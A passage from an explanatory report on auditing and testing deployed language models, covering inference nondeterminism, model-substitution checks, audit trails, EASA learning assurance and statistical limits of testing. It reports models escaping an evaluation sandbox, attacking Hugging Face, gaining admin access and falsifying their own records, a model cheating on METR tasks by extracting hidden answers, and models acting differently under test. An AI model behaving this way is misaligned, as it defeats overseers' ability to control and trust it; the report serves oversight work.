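*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traces this mainly to the server's workload, although people often blame processors that work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order. A server processes several users' requests together as a batch, and the software divides up the additions differently for small and large batches to keep the processors busy. The bank's request can therefore get a different answer depending on how many other people are using the server, even though no information passes between the requests.

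The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

Thinking Machines Lab then rewrote the software to add the numbers in the same order for every batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests, the first version of the rewritten software took 55, and an improved version took 42. The company had not tried hard to optimise the rewritten software, so these figures may overstate the slowdown.

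The remedy helps an investigator only if the operator was using it when the model wrote the original answer. The trail must also identify the hardware and software version, because changing either can alter the arithmetic again. If the model picked tokens at random, the investigator also needs the random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random choices.

For most complaints, the bank can rely on the stored conversation instead of an exact replay, because the conversation is better evidence of what the assistant told the customer. A replay that differs from the record does not prove that the record is false. The bank could also run the questions several hundred times under the old and new instructions to estimate how often each leads to unsuitable advice, which also matters for its other customers.

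### Checking which model answered

The trail records the model that the bank requested, but the supplier might have used another. The first precaution is version pinning, in which the bank requests a fixed version of the model instead of the newest one. This protects the bank from announced updates, but the bank still has to trust that the supplier used the version it requested.

A supplier can save money by substituting a smaller model or a quantized one, which stores its weights with less precision. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial resellers, found that substitution was widespread among those it tested.

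One service sold access to what it called GPT-5, but its answers matched the statistical signature of GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) distinguishes replacing the model for every request from replacing it for only some, which is harder to notice.

Outsiders can look for substitution by comparing the service's answers with those of a genuine copy of the model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of doing this. Classifiers from earlier research could tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy but did no better than guessing when the substitute was a quantized version of the same model. A statistical test that compared whole sets of answers did better on some models. But when the substitute produced only 20% of the answers, the test flagged a substitution about as often as it would have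 for an honest supplier.

The probabilities a model assigns to its tokens reveal more than the text does. To use them, an auditor needs a reference copy of the model and a supplier willing to disclose them. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that many verification methods depend on access that users and outside auditors of commercial services don't have.

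These tests can also wrongly report that an honest supplier has substituted a model. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied services that write code, whose suppliers may legitimately change the instructions or switch off written reasoning without changing the model. They ran one honest model in nine permitted configurations. Their test wrongly reported a substitution in 68.6% of audits when they compared the model's behaviour with the default configuration alone, but in 1.4% when they compared it with all nine. Collecting more evidence made the first comparison worse, because it made the harmless differences easier to detect. Auditors can therefore test a supplier more fairly if it lists its permitted configurations.

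For a closed model, Lu and colleagues take their reference answers from the developer's own service. Comparing against these answers can expose a dishonest reseller, but not a developer that has changed the model for everyone. A test run today also cannot establish which model answered in March, so the bank would have to test regularly and add the results to its audit trail.

Trusted hardware offers stronger evidence. Some processors can run a program in an isolated area and issue a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies the software and weights inside. If the auditor recorded a hash of the weights she examined, she can compare it with the one in the statement. In 2025, Cai and colleagues measured how much this slowed a small model on one Nvidia H100 chip. Output fell by about 3% with 64 simultaneous requests, from 971 to 943 tokens a second, and by about 15% with a single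 request. The supplier has to offer the service, and the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

A cryptographic proof of inference would remove the need to trust the manufacturer. The supplier publishes a mathematical fingerprint of its weights and sends each answer with a proof that those weights produced it. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. Cai and colleagues do not quantify the extra computation these proofs require, but describe it as substantial for large models.

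### Investigating an incident from its records

A 2026 investigation tested how much outsiders can learn from records of a complicated failure. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation that July escaped their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to examine the models' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research could establish in six days at OpenAI's offices.

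They received about 1.2 million entries from a message board that the models had set up without permission. These entries amounted to more than 70,000 messages and files. They also received about 1,300 transcripts of the models' actions and written reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. From these records, they concluded that about 1,200 copies of the models had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

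OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators reported that these were incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which were also in the first set. METR says the additional material led it to expand and revise its report significantly.

To estimate what was still missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcripts of the copies that had written them. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the board. Most transcripts were missing a small part, and none gave the times of individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct those times.

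The models had also falsified records of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases that METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones. Before OpenAI copied the messages, the models had also gained administrator access to the system that held them. METR thinks it unlikely that the models altered the board significantly, but cannot exclude it. A hash chain would not have exposed entries that were false when the system first logged them. It is safer for something outside the model's reach to create and store the entries.

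Three people could not read this much text in six days, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. The copies produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. One overlooked a large amount of data, another invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and some adopted the viewpoint of the models they were reviewing. METR took a while to catch some of the errors and expects that others remain. It also could not rule out deliberate deception, though it noticed none.

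The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and could request more data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems or run the model chiefly responsible. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report says otherwise, and praises the company's openness. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted the independence of American air-accident investigators. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved and search their training data.

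### Privacy, storage and completeness

A complete record of the mortgage assistant would include every conversation, in which customers may mention their debts, illnesses and divorces. Ojewale and colleagues recommend recording as little personal content as possible. In their design, the main trail can hold just a hash of each request and answer, while the full text stays in a separate log with stricter access.

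This protects customers, but the bank cannot recover deleted text from a hash. If the bank deletes conversations after three months and the complaint arrives in the fifth, it can still identify the configuration from the trail but can no longer read the advice. If the customer kept an exact copy, the bank could hash it and look for a match, though even a missing space would prevent one. Hashes of short messages also offer limited privacy, because someone can hash a list of likely messages and see which one matches.

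Storage is a smaller problem. If the bank stores 10,000 conversations a day at 20 kilobytes each, a year's records take up about 73 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone. Finding the relevant entries among millions is harder, as METR discovered. A large archive of private conversations is also attractive to thieves, and managers could use it to monitor staff. Ojewale and colleagues therefore want the trail to also record who inspects it.

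Records of configurations and approvals contain almost nothing about customers, so privacy is a weaker reason to delete them. They also take up little space, and the bank can keep them for as long as anyone might complain. Deciding how long to keep the conversations is harder, and the law may limit the choice. Article 12 of the EU AI Act, for example, requires automatic logging in high-risk systems. When a complaint arrives, the bank should stop deleting conversations from the affected deployment, because other customers may have received the same advice and not yet discovered the problem.

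## Linking requirements to components, tests and monitoring

With a good audit trail, a hospital can find out which model version drafted a patient's note. It also needs to know whether anyone had tested that version on such notes, against what requirement and with what result. In ordinary software, developers can link requirements to tests through the code, but language models need a different method. Europe's aviation regulator has developed one for simpler neural networks, and parts of it suit a system built around a language model.

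### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes its method, learning assurance, in a concept paper whose second issue dates from March 2024. Learning assurance covers everything a developer does to show, with adequate confidence, that it has found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The trained model must perform at the required level, generalise to unseen data and stay robust in adverse conditions.

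The paper is non-binding guidance and covers only models that developers freeze before approval. It leaves out reinforcement learning, which EASA (2026) included in a third issue, released for comment in June 2026. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about that draft, reports that the draft cautiously allows off-the-shelf models such as language models but strictly limits how critical their tasks may be. A hospital that uses the 2024 method is applying it by analogy.

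Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left side runs down from the requirements to the code, and the right side runs up through tests of larger and larger parts of the system. *CoDANN II* (2021), a joint report by EASA and the company Daedalean, describes a W-shaped version that the two had identified in 2020. The W has a second dip because engineers test the model both as a trained network on a development computer and as a program on the machine that will run it in service.

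Suppose a company is developing a camera system that warns pilots about nearby aircraft. The company starts with the intended function and lists the people who will use the system, the tasks they will do with it and the decisions that remain with the pilot. Its scenarios must include some in which the system performs badly, for example because the lens is dirty.

The company then defines the operational domain, the conditions in which the system has to work, such as daylight flight below 10,000 feet in clear, hazy or rainy weather. The network receives only images, so EASA also wants a finer description for the model, which it calls the operational design domain. "Daylight" becomes a range of image brightness, and the aircraft's vibration becomes an amount of blur. The company records the condition in the operational domain that each parameter comes from.

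Developers have to decide how to write these descriptions. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) offers a procedure and a standard table of parameters and ranges. For a collision-avoidance system, this approach produced a more detailed design domain than other descriptions of the same task. The extra detail is useful only if it captures conditions that affect performance, and comparing descriptions cannot show whether it does.

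The design domain determines the data requirements. The company has to state where the images came from, how accurate the images and their labels must be, how it will protect them from corruption and how it will show that they cover the domain. One method divides the domain into boxes and counts the images in each. Five bands of distance, four of brightness and three kinds of weather make 60 boxes. If the box for distant aircraft in dim, rainy conditions is empty, the company has found a gap. *Verifiable ODD Coverage in AI-Based Systems* (2026) uses VerticalCAS, an airborne collision-avoidance system, to try out a way of verifying coverage. The company then divides the images into a training set, a validation set for choosing between versions of the model, and a test set that shares no images with the other two.

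During training, the company records the network's architecture, the learning algorithm, the settings, the hardware and software, and how the error fell over time. It also has to show that it can reproduce the process. If it later compresses the model to run on a smaller computer, it records the change and assesses its effect.

The company then verifies the trained model. It measures performance on the test set, checks the model against each requirement that applies to it, and tries slightly altered images, rare conditions, images from outside the domain and images designed to fool the network. If the results are poor, the engineers may go back and change the data or the settings. They may then need a new test set, because the old one has influenced the model.

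EASA also wants a limit on how much worse the model could perform in service than in development. A classic formula for this is:

- gap < √((d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

Here n is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails, and d, the VC dimension, measures how many different patterns that type of model could fit. With d = 1,000, n = 100,000 and δ = 5%, the limit is 0.23, so a model with 2% errors in development could have up to 25% in service. Reducing the limit to 0.01 would take about 125 million examples. According to the concept paper, the limits for large models such as neural networks are often too loose unless there is an unreasonable amount of data. For now, it suggests limits based on a large separate test set instead.

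For integration, the company converts the frozen model to run on the aircraft's computer and reruns the test set there, since different arithmetic could change the output. It then tests the model together with the camera and the rest of the system. Finally, reviewers go back through the whole process and check, among other things, that the tests cover every pair of domain parameters, such as low light combined with rain.

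The company's experts review the requirements early on, but they can only find out in service whether the warnings help pilots avoid other aircraft. The system therefore has to record data in flight and detect images from outside its design domain. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking developers what they will do after deployment to detect declining performance, changes in the data, misuse and unexpected behaviour.

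### The substitute for a line of code

An engineer could point to the line containing 300 in the altitude device's code. In the camera system, she can trace a requirement, such as detecting aircraft two miles away in rain, to the design-domain parameters for distance and weather, the images that cover them, the record of the training run, the frozen model file and that file's score on the matching test images. Measured performance within a declared domain takes the place of the line of code. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA's 2026 draft calls the two domain descriptions a "proxy" for traceability.

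An engineer can explain less with this proxy than with the original link. If the camera misses an aircraft, she can find out whether the conditions were inside the domain and how often the model failed in similar conditions during testing, but she cannot identify which part of the model caused the miss. Retraining the model to do better in rain would also put its clear-weather results in doubt, because the same weights produce both.

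Designers can limit how much depends on the proxy by implementing requirements in the system's ordinary software, rather than in the model, wherever possible. Each of those requirements can then be linked to a line of code as usual.

### A hospital assistant that drafts visit notes

Suppose a hospital wants an assistant that drafts the note for each clinic visit from the visit's transcript and the patient's test results. The hospital needs every abnormal result to be followed up. The figures in this example are invented.

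The hospital must first define its terms. It calls a result abnormal if the laboratory flags it, and open until somebody acts on it or records why no action is needed. It limits the operational domain to adults in its general medical clinics, conversations in English without an interpreter, and results from its own laboratory. Ordinary software can check most of these conditions before the assistant starts.

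System requirement SYS-1 is that every result open at the time of the visit appears in the signed note with a next step, a person responsible and a date. This does not fully meet the need, because some results arrive after the doctor has signed. The hospital needs a separate alert for these results, with its own requirement. Otherwise the assistant could pass every test while late abnormal results went unnoticed.

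Four parts of the system contribute to SYS-1. Retrieval fetches the open results, the model drafts the note, a checker compares the draft with the results, and the clinician reviews it. To simplify the comparison, the designers require the model to write the laboratory's number for each result beside the relevant sentence. No doctor asked for these numbers, so this is a derived requirement, and the people responsible for patient safety should consider whether it could cause harm. For example, a doctor might mistake one of the numbers for a measurement.

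| ID | Requirement | Test | Threshold | Result | Owner | Monitor in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RET-1 | Retrieval fetches every open abnormal result | 1,000 past visits with known results | All fetched | All fetched | Records team | Daily comparison with the laboratory's list |
| MOD-1 | The draft gives each fetched result's number, value and a suitable next step | 1,000 abnormal results, with drafts marked by doctors | 98% correct | 98.2% | AI team | Doctors mark 100 drafts a month |
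| CHK-1 | The checker blocks a draft that omits a fetched result or misstates its value | 500 drafts with planted errors | All blocked | All blocked | Software team | Weekly share of drafts blocked |
| REV-1 | The clinician corrects unsuitable next steps before signing | 100 drafts with planted unsuitable steps | 90 corrected | 93 corrected | Head of clinic | Monthly search for results open after 30 days |

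Suppose the laboratory flags result 4471, a dangerously high potassium level of 6.1. Retrieval adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes, "Potassium 6.1 (4471), repeat the test today." The checker finds the result number and the value. The doctor agrees that the test should be repeated, names the nurse who will take the blood, and signs. The system logs each stage under the requirement's identifier.

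If nobody repeats the test, an investigator can go through the log in order. If retrieval never fetched result 4471, it violated RET-1. If retrieval fetched the result but the signed note omits it, the model and the checker both failed. If the note reads "repeat the test in three months", the model proposed an unsuitable step and the doctor did not correct it. The investigator can then use the failed requirement to find the test that should have exposed the weakness and the person who has to fix it.

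The model made 18 errors in the MOD-1 test. The checker would block the 15 that were omissions or wrong values, but not the three that were unsuitable next steps. At that rate, the hospital can expect about 30 unsuitable steps to reach the doctors for every 10,000 abnormal results. If the doctors corrected 93% of them, they would miss about two.

That estimate is probably optimistic. Every draft in the REV-1 test contained an error, but nearly all drafts in the clinic are right, so doctors there may stop reading them closely. EASA warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The monthly search for open results is a useful safeguard because it checks directly whether the need is met and works whichever component failed. But it would come far too late for the patient with high potassium, so the hospital should search for open urgent results every day.

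### A new model version

Suppose the supplier replaces the model with a new version and the hospital changes nothing else. The links show which evidence the change affects:

| Evidence | After the change |
|---|---|
| Definitions and operational domain | Still valid, because they describe the hospital's patients and practice |
| RET-1 result | Still valid if an ordinary database query fetches the results, expired if the model writes the query |
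| MOD-1 result | Expired |
| CHK-1 result | Still valid for the code, but repeat the test on drafts from the new version, which may write values differently |
| REV-1 result | In doubt, because the new version's errors may be harder to notice |
| Monitoring figures | Useful for comparison, but no longer evidence about the model in service |

The hospital can reuse the MOD-1 test cases and threshold. But if its staff used those cases to improve the instructions for the old version, they need new cases, just as the camera's engineers do after they adjust the network.

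EASA has a similar table for four kinds of change, such as using a model at another airport or running it on new hardware. After a hardware change, the developer can keep most of the evidence about data and training but has to repeat the implementation tests. A new version of the model is not one of the four. A hospital that does not know what the supplier changed would be wise to treat the new version as a different model.

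Suppose the new version passes the MOD-1 test with a score of 98.9%, compared with 98.2% for the old version. Of its 11 errors, one is an omission and ten are unsuitable next steps. For every 10,000 results, about 100 unsuitable steps would reach the doctors, up from 30. If the doctors still corrected 93% of them, they would miss about seven instead of two, which would put more patients at risk despite the higher score.

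The mistake is in MOD-1, which combines two behaviours that have different safeguards. The hospital should split it into one requirement for including the results correctly and a stricter one for the next steps. It should also test more cases before rejecting the new version, because a difference between three and ten errors could partly be due to chance.

### Where the links weaken

The notes example works because the hospital could say precisely what it wanted. If it had required the notes to be "helpful", one doctor might have wanted a short draft and another might have wanted every result, so the same note could have passed or failed depending on who judged it. The hospital could instead require that doctors change no more than three sentences per draft, but doctors also make few changes to drafts they barely read. A measurable substitute usually captures only part of a vague requirement,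 so the hospital should keep the substitute linked to the original need and record what it leaves out.

Even precise requirements cannot cover everything a model might do. In conventional development, engineers break a system's requirements into smaller ones for each component, a process called flow-down. EASA states that the behaviour of systems that learn from data may be "difficult to describe fully through flow-down of requirements". The visit-note model might attribute a mother's diabetes to the patient, or record a joke as a symptom. The hospital can write a requirement to rule out each of these errors only after somebody thinks of it or it happens.

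The hospital also cannot search the model's weights for undocumented functions the way an aircraft manufacturer can search its code. It could fill every cell of its table and still have tested only the behaviour it thought to write down. To find other faults, doctors could compare some drafts with the transcripts without a checklist, and the hospital could turn each new kind of fault into a requirement with its own test and monitor.

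General-purpose models also break the link between requirements and training data, because their developers train them before anyone plans to use them for visit notes. The camera company derived its data requirements from the intended function, but the hospital has to choose a function for a model that already exists. EASA's concept paper covers the comparable case of a company that buys a finished model. The buyer checks that the model suits the requirements and prepares its own test data to the usual standard. It can rely on the supplier's documentation for much of the evidence about training, but if that documentation is inadequate, the buyer has to meet the corresponding objectives itself.

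If a developer keeps secret how it trained a language model, a hospital could still assemble good test data from its own visits and link its requirements to the finished model's test results. It could not link them to the data and training that produced the model, because it could not supply that evidence itself. If the hospital trained the model further on its own notes, it would also have to produce the training evidence for that stage.

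The concept paper also tells buyers to deactivate functions they do not use. The model that drafts the notes can probably also translate poems and recommend drug doses, and the hospital cannot simply switch these abilities off in the weights. It can make them harder to use by keeping the instructions fixed, giving staff no box for free-text questions and rejecting drafts that do not fit a set form. These restrictions are ordinary software, so the hospital can test them and link each to a requirement. However, the model could still put an unrequested dose in any field of the form that allows free text.

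### Developers' behaviour specifications

Some developers publish long descriptions of how they want their models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. These documents look like the missing requirements for a general-purpose model, and a hospital can use them that way to a limited extent.

Suppose a specification includes a rule that the model follows an operator's formatting instructions unless they conflict with something more important. MOD-1 depends on this rule, because the checker needs the model to write the laboratory's numbers. The hospital can record the rule as an assumption and link it to MOD-1 and CHK-1, so that it knows what to re-examine if the developer changes the rule. The rule is only a statement of intent, so to use it as evidence, the hospital would need the developer's test results for that rule on the exact model version it uses, and would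 have to confirm them on its own notes.

A broad rule such as "be honest about uncertainty" is harder to use. It might require a model to write "possible pneumonia" when the doctor sounded unsure, but a hospital could reasonably prefer the doctor's exact words. The developer wrote the rule for millions of different conversations and may not have considered clinical notes. A model that follows its developer's specification can therefore still fail the hospital's requirements.

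Developers report many of their test results in system cards, the long documents that accompany a new model. A reader interested in one risk may have to gather the requirement, the test, the result and the exceptions from different chapters, and then do the same for the previous version. Developers could make this much easier by also publishing the contents as linked records. Each safety requirement would have an entry listing the hazard it addresses, its tests and their results, the version tested and any known exceptions.

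The hospital could then link its own monitors to these entries. For example, OpenAI's documents for GPT-6 Astra report that its written reasoning reveals less than its predecessor's did. A hospital that used software to check the older model's reasoning for signs of trouble would need to find that statement before it upgraded. With linked records, a change in the entry on monitorability could alert the hospital automatically. The records would be no more complete than the testing behind them, and an entry could leave out qualifications that a paragraph would include.

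### Using language models to maintain the links

A large system can have thousands of links, and people often neglect the tedious work of keeping them up to date. A language model can help by comparing the text of each requirement with that of each test, suggesting which belong together and flagging links that a change has made doubtful. It can match "omits a fetched result" with "missing laboratory value", which describe the same fault but share no words.

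The accuracy of such a tool can be misleading, because most possible links are wrong. Suppose a project has 200 requirements and 1,000 tests, which make 200,000 possible pairs, of which 1,000 are real links. A tool that judged 99% of both real and false pairs correctly would find 990 of the real links, but it would also propose 1,990 false ones, so two thirds of its suggestions would be wrong. A tool that never proposed any link would be 99.5% accurate. An assessment should therefore measure what share of a tool's suggestions are right and what share of the real links it finds.

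If the tool misses a real link, an engineer who changes a requirement may not repeat the test that depends on it. If the tool proposes a false link, the requirement may appear to have a test when it has none. False links are easier to catch, because a person can read the two texts side by side, whereas finding a missing link requires searching the tests for something the tool did not suggest.

Checking can also become circular if the same model writes the requirements, the tests and the links. Suppose the hospital asks a model to turn "follow up abnormal results" into detailed requirements, and the model takes "abnormal" to mean "too high". It then writes tests with high potassium, glucose and cholesterol, and links them all correctly. Every requirement has a passing test, but nobody has checked whether the assistant follows up a dangerously low sodium level. A second model from another developer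 might notice the mistake, but it may have been trained on similar text and make the same one.

EASA offers a sensible rule for AI tools that approved aviation organisations use. A tool may need no approval of its own if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without this check, somebody should qualify the tool, which means showing that it is reliable enough for the risk involved. A hospital that followed this rule could freely use a model to suggest links that an engineer then confirms, but would need much stronger evidence of the model's reliability before letting it decide which tests to skip after an upgrade.

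Independent verification has to look for links the tool missed as well as check the ones it suggested. The hospital could delete 50 known links, add 50 false ones and count how many of the changes the tool and its human reviewer notice. For the requirements that matter most, a clinician could write a few test cases directly from the need, without seeing the model's requirements or tests. A clinician asked for examples of abnormal results would probably include a low one.

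## What tests and output checks can establish

A hospital can count how often a model's summaries mention an allergy, even if it cannot trace the allergy through the model's weights. If the system passes enough tests, the hospital can use statistics to put an upper limit on how often it fails, but the tests must meet conditions that are hard to satisfy with language models. The hospital can also check every summary before anyone uses it, but then it needs to know how often the check fails.

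### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that the system fails on one case. If the cases are independent, the chance that it passes n of them in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually rule out any value of p that would produce such a perfect run less than 5% of the time. The largest remaining value satisfies:

- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
- p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small

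After 3,000 tests without a failure, the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. This is an upper limit, not an estimate of the failure rate. A system that failed in an average of 1 in 1,000 cases would still pass all 3,000 tests about one time in 20.

The rule also gives the number of tests needed for a target. In this table, a doctor takes two minutes to mark each summary and works 1,800 hours a year:

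| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no failures | Marking time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 5.6 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 56,000 years |

If one test fails, the first figure rises from 3,000 tests to about 4,700. Smaller tests establish less. For example, the visit-note checker blocked all 500 drafts with planted errors, but it could still miss six in 1,000 such drafts.

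People who approve systems may not know how small a test was. *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) describes reviews at the bank BNP Paribas, where engineers run the tests and bring a summary slide to the meeting. One reviewer asked what lay behind a score of 0.50 for a model's willingness to disclose that it is an AI. Somebody had to search a 209-line log to find the ten answers behind the score. If five of the ten were right, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

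### Why one in a billion is out of reach

Two papers from 1993 explain why testing cannot establish the failure rates that engineers want for the most critical software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a program allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, one copy would run for 1.14 million years before failing, and ten thousand copies running at once would take 114 years to produce the first failure.

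Their formula for the expected test time shows what could shorten it:

- test time ≈ R · K · t / P

R is the time each test takes, K is how often the program receives an input in service, t is the length of the mission and P is the allowed chance of failure. The figure of 1.14 million years assumes ten inputs a second and a tenth of a second per test. If the program received one input a day and the tests were just as quick, 1.3 years of testing would be enough.

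This exception does little to help with language models, because somebody also has to determine whether each answer is correct, which, as Butler and Finelli point out, can take much longer than producing it. A supplier can generate thousands of discharge summaries at once, while a hospital needs only one per stay, but the doctor's two minutes of checking per summary limit how fast they can be tested. An automatic grader would be faster, but one that was wrong once in 10,000 cases would make about 300,000 mistakes in three billion tests.

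Fixing faults as they appear doesn't close the gap either. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, and the rest take longer and longer to appear. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

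Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that if a tester starts with no other knowledge and a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, she should put the chance that it will run another t hours without failing at t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours, the chance is 50% for another 1,000 hours but only 0.1% for another million. To be confident that the program will run for a million hours without failing, she needs strong reasons from outside the test.

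A developer's good record is one such reason, but it provides only limited assurance. By a similar calculation, a development method that has succeeded on all ten past projects has a one-in-twelve chance of failing on the next, even if the new project closely resembles the old ones.

Safety standards reflect the difficulty of demonstrating ultra-high software reliability through testing. As Littlewood and Strigini quote it, the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours excluded software faults. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level while recognising that such testing can hardly demonstrate reliability that high.

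Many uses of language models don't require a failure rate anywhere near as low as one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. Likewise, if a hospital's doctors omit an allergy from one summary in 200, 3,000 successful tests would be good evidence that the system does better, provided the tests were sound.

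### Test cases that differ from real use

The rule of three applies only to cases like the ones tested. Suppose a system omits an allergy from 0.1% of simple notes and 5% of complicated ones. If 1% of the test notes are complicated, it fails on about 0.15% of them overall. In a clinic where 20% of the notes are complicated, the same system fails on about 1.1%, or about seven times as often.

Tests of language models can also differ from use because the test may have been in their training data. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that developers widely used to compare models. Each problem comes from a real fault in public software. The model receives a description of the fault and the unrepaired program, and hidden tests check whether its repair works.

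OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether models had memorised the benchmark's answers. OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Google's model reproduced one problem and its solution when given only the task's identifier. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, and stopped reporting them.

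A model may have been trained on the material used to test it. A hospital can reduce this risk by testing the model on the hospital's own recent notes, which no developer could have used. If the developer keeps the training data secret, the hospital cannot easily rule out the risk for a published medical test.

### Test cases that fail together

Three thousand summaries provide less evidence if they come from 300 patients with ten notes each. In the worst case, the model handles all of a patient's notes in the same way, so the hospital has 300 independent tests and can rule out only a failure rate above 1 in 100. The actual limit would probably lie between that and the limit for 3,000 independent tests. Running one note through the model ten times adds even less evidence, because it mainly measures how much the output varies by chance.

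The problems in SWE-bench Verified are clustered in this way too. All 500 come from 12 software projects, according to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified*, where the research organisation now labels the benchmark "Flawed". If a model has learned one of those projects well, it may do well on many problems at once.

### Graders that make mistakes

A tester can compare a sensor's reading with the correct value, but many requests to a language model have no single correct answer, as Quériaux and colleagues note. Someone therefore has to write a grader, such as hidden tests or instructions for a second model, and the grader can be wrong.

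OpenAI's audit found this problem in SWE-bench Verified as well. It covered 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's models did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the 138, the hidden tests checked for particular details of the solution that the task didn't require. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name failed. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

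The audit covered the problems most likely to be flawed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. Still, about 82 problems were flawed, or 16% of the full 500, even though three experts had independently screened each one in 2024.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. For 9.4% of the tasks, human reviewers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass.

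The rule of three gives a weaker bound when graders miss failures. If a grader detects only 60% of failures, 3,000 tests without a reported failure rule out failure rates above 1 in 600, instead of 1 in 1,000.

Model-based graders can disagree widely. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) compared two of them on thousands of answers to potentially harmful requests. They agreed at least 97.9% of the time on whether the model had refused, but much less on whether it had given unsafe help. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on unsafe help was 0.47 for one model's answers and 0.21 for another's.

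Replacing one grader with the other raised the measured rate of unsafe help from 6.4% to 17.4%. Whatever the true rate was, at least one grader was wrong by 5.5 percentage points or more. Comparisons changed less than absolute rates. When the researchers swapped the graders, one difference between two versions of the requests changed only from 11.5 to 9.9 points. An auditor can therefore trust a model-based grader somewhat more to rank two systems than to certify a failure rate.

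Disagreement between graders doesn't show which one is wrong, so someone has to compare their judgments with people's, as Agnoli and colleagues did for the checker they used on Google's health overviews.

Even a grader that detects everything needs a rule for what counts as success. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of software task, in a skilled person's working time, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The result depended on how METR treated these attempts:

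| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the question is whether the model did the work, but a model that cheated might have been able to do the work without cheating. METR relied partly on other benchmark scores and on the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. An auditor who received only the first figure would not have known how weak the evidence was.

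### Models that recognise a test

A test is also misleading if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. Suppose a model omits an allergy from one in 200 real summaries, but from only one in 5,000 when the notes look artificial. It would have about a 55% chance of passing all of 3,000 artificial tests. If it did, the hospital would wrongly conclude that the model failed less than once in 1,000 cases.

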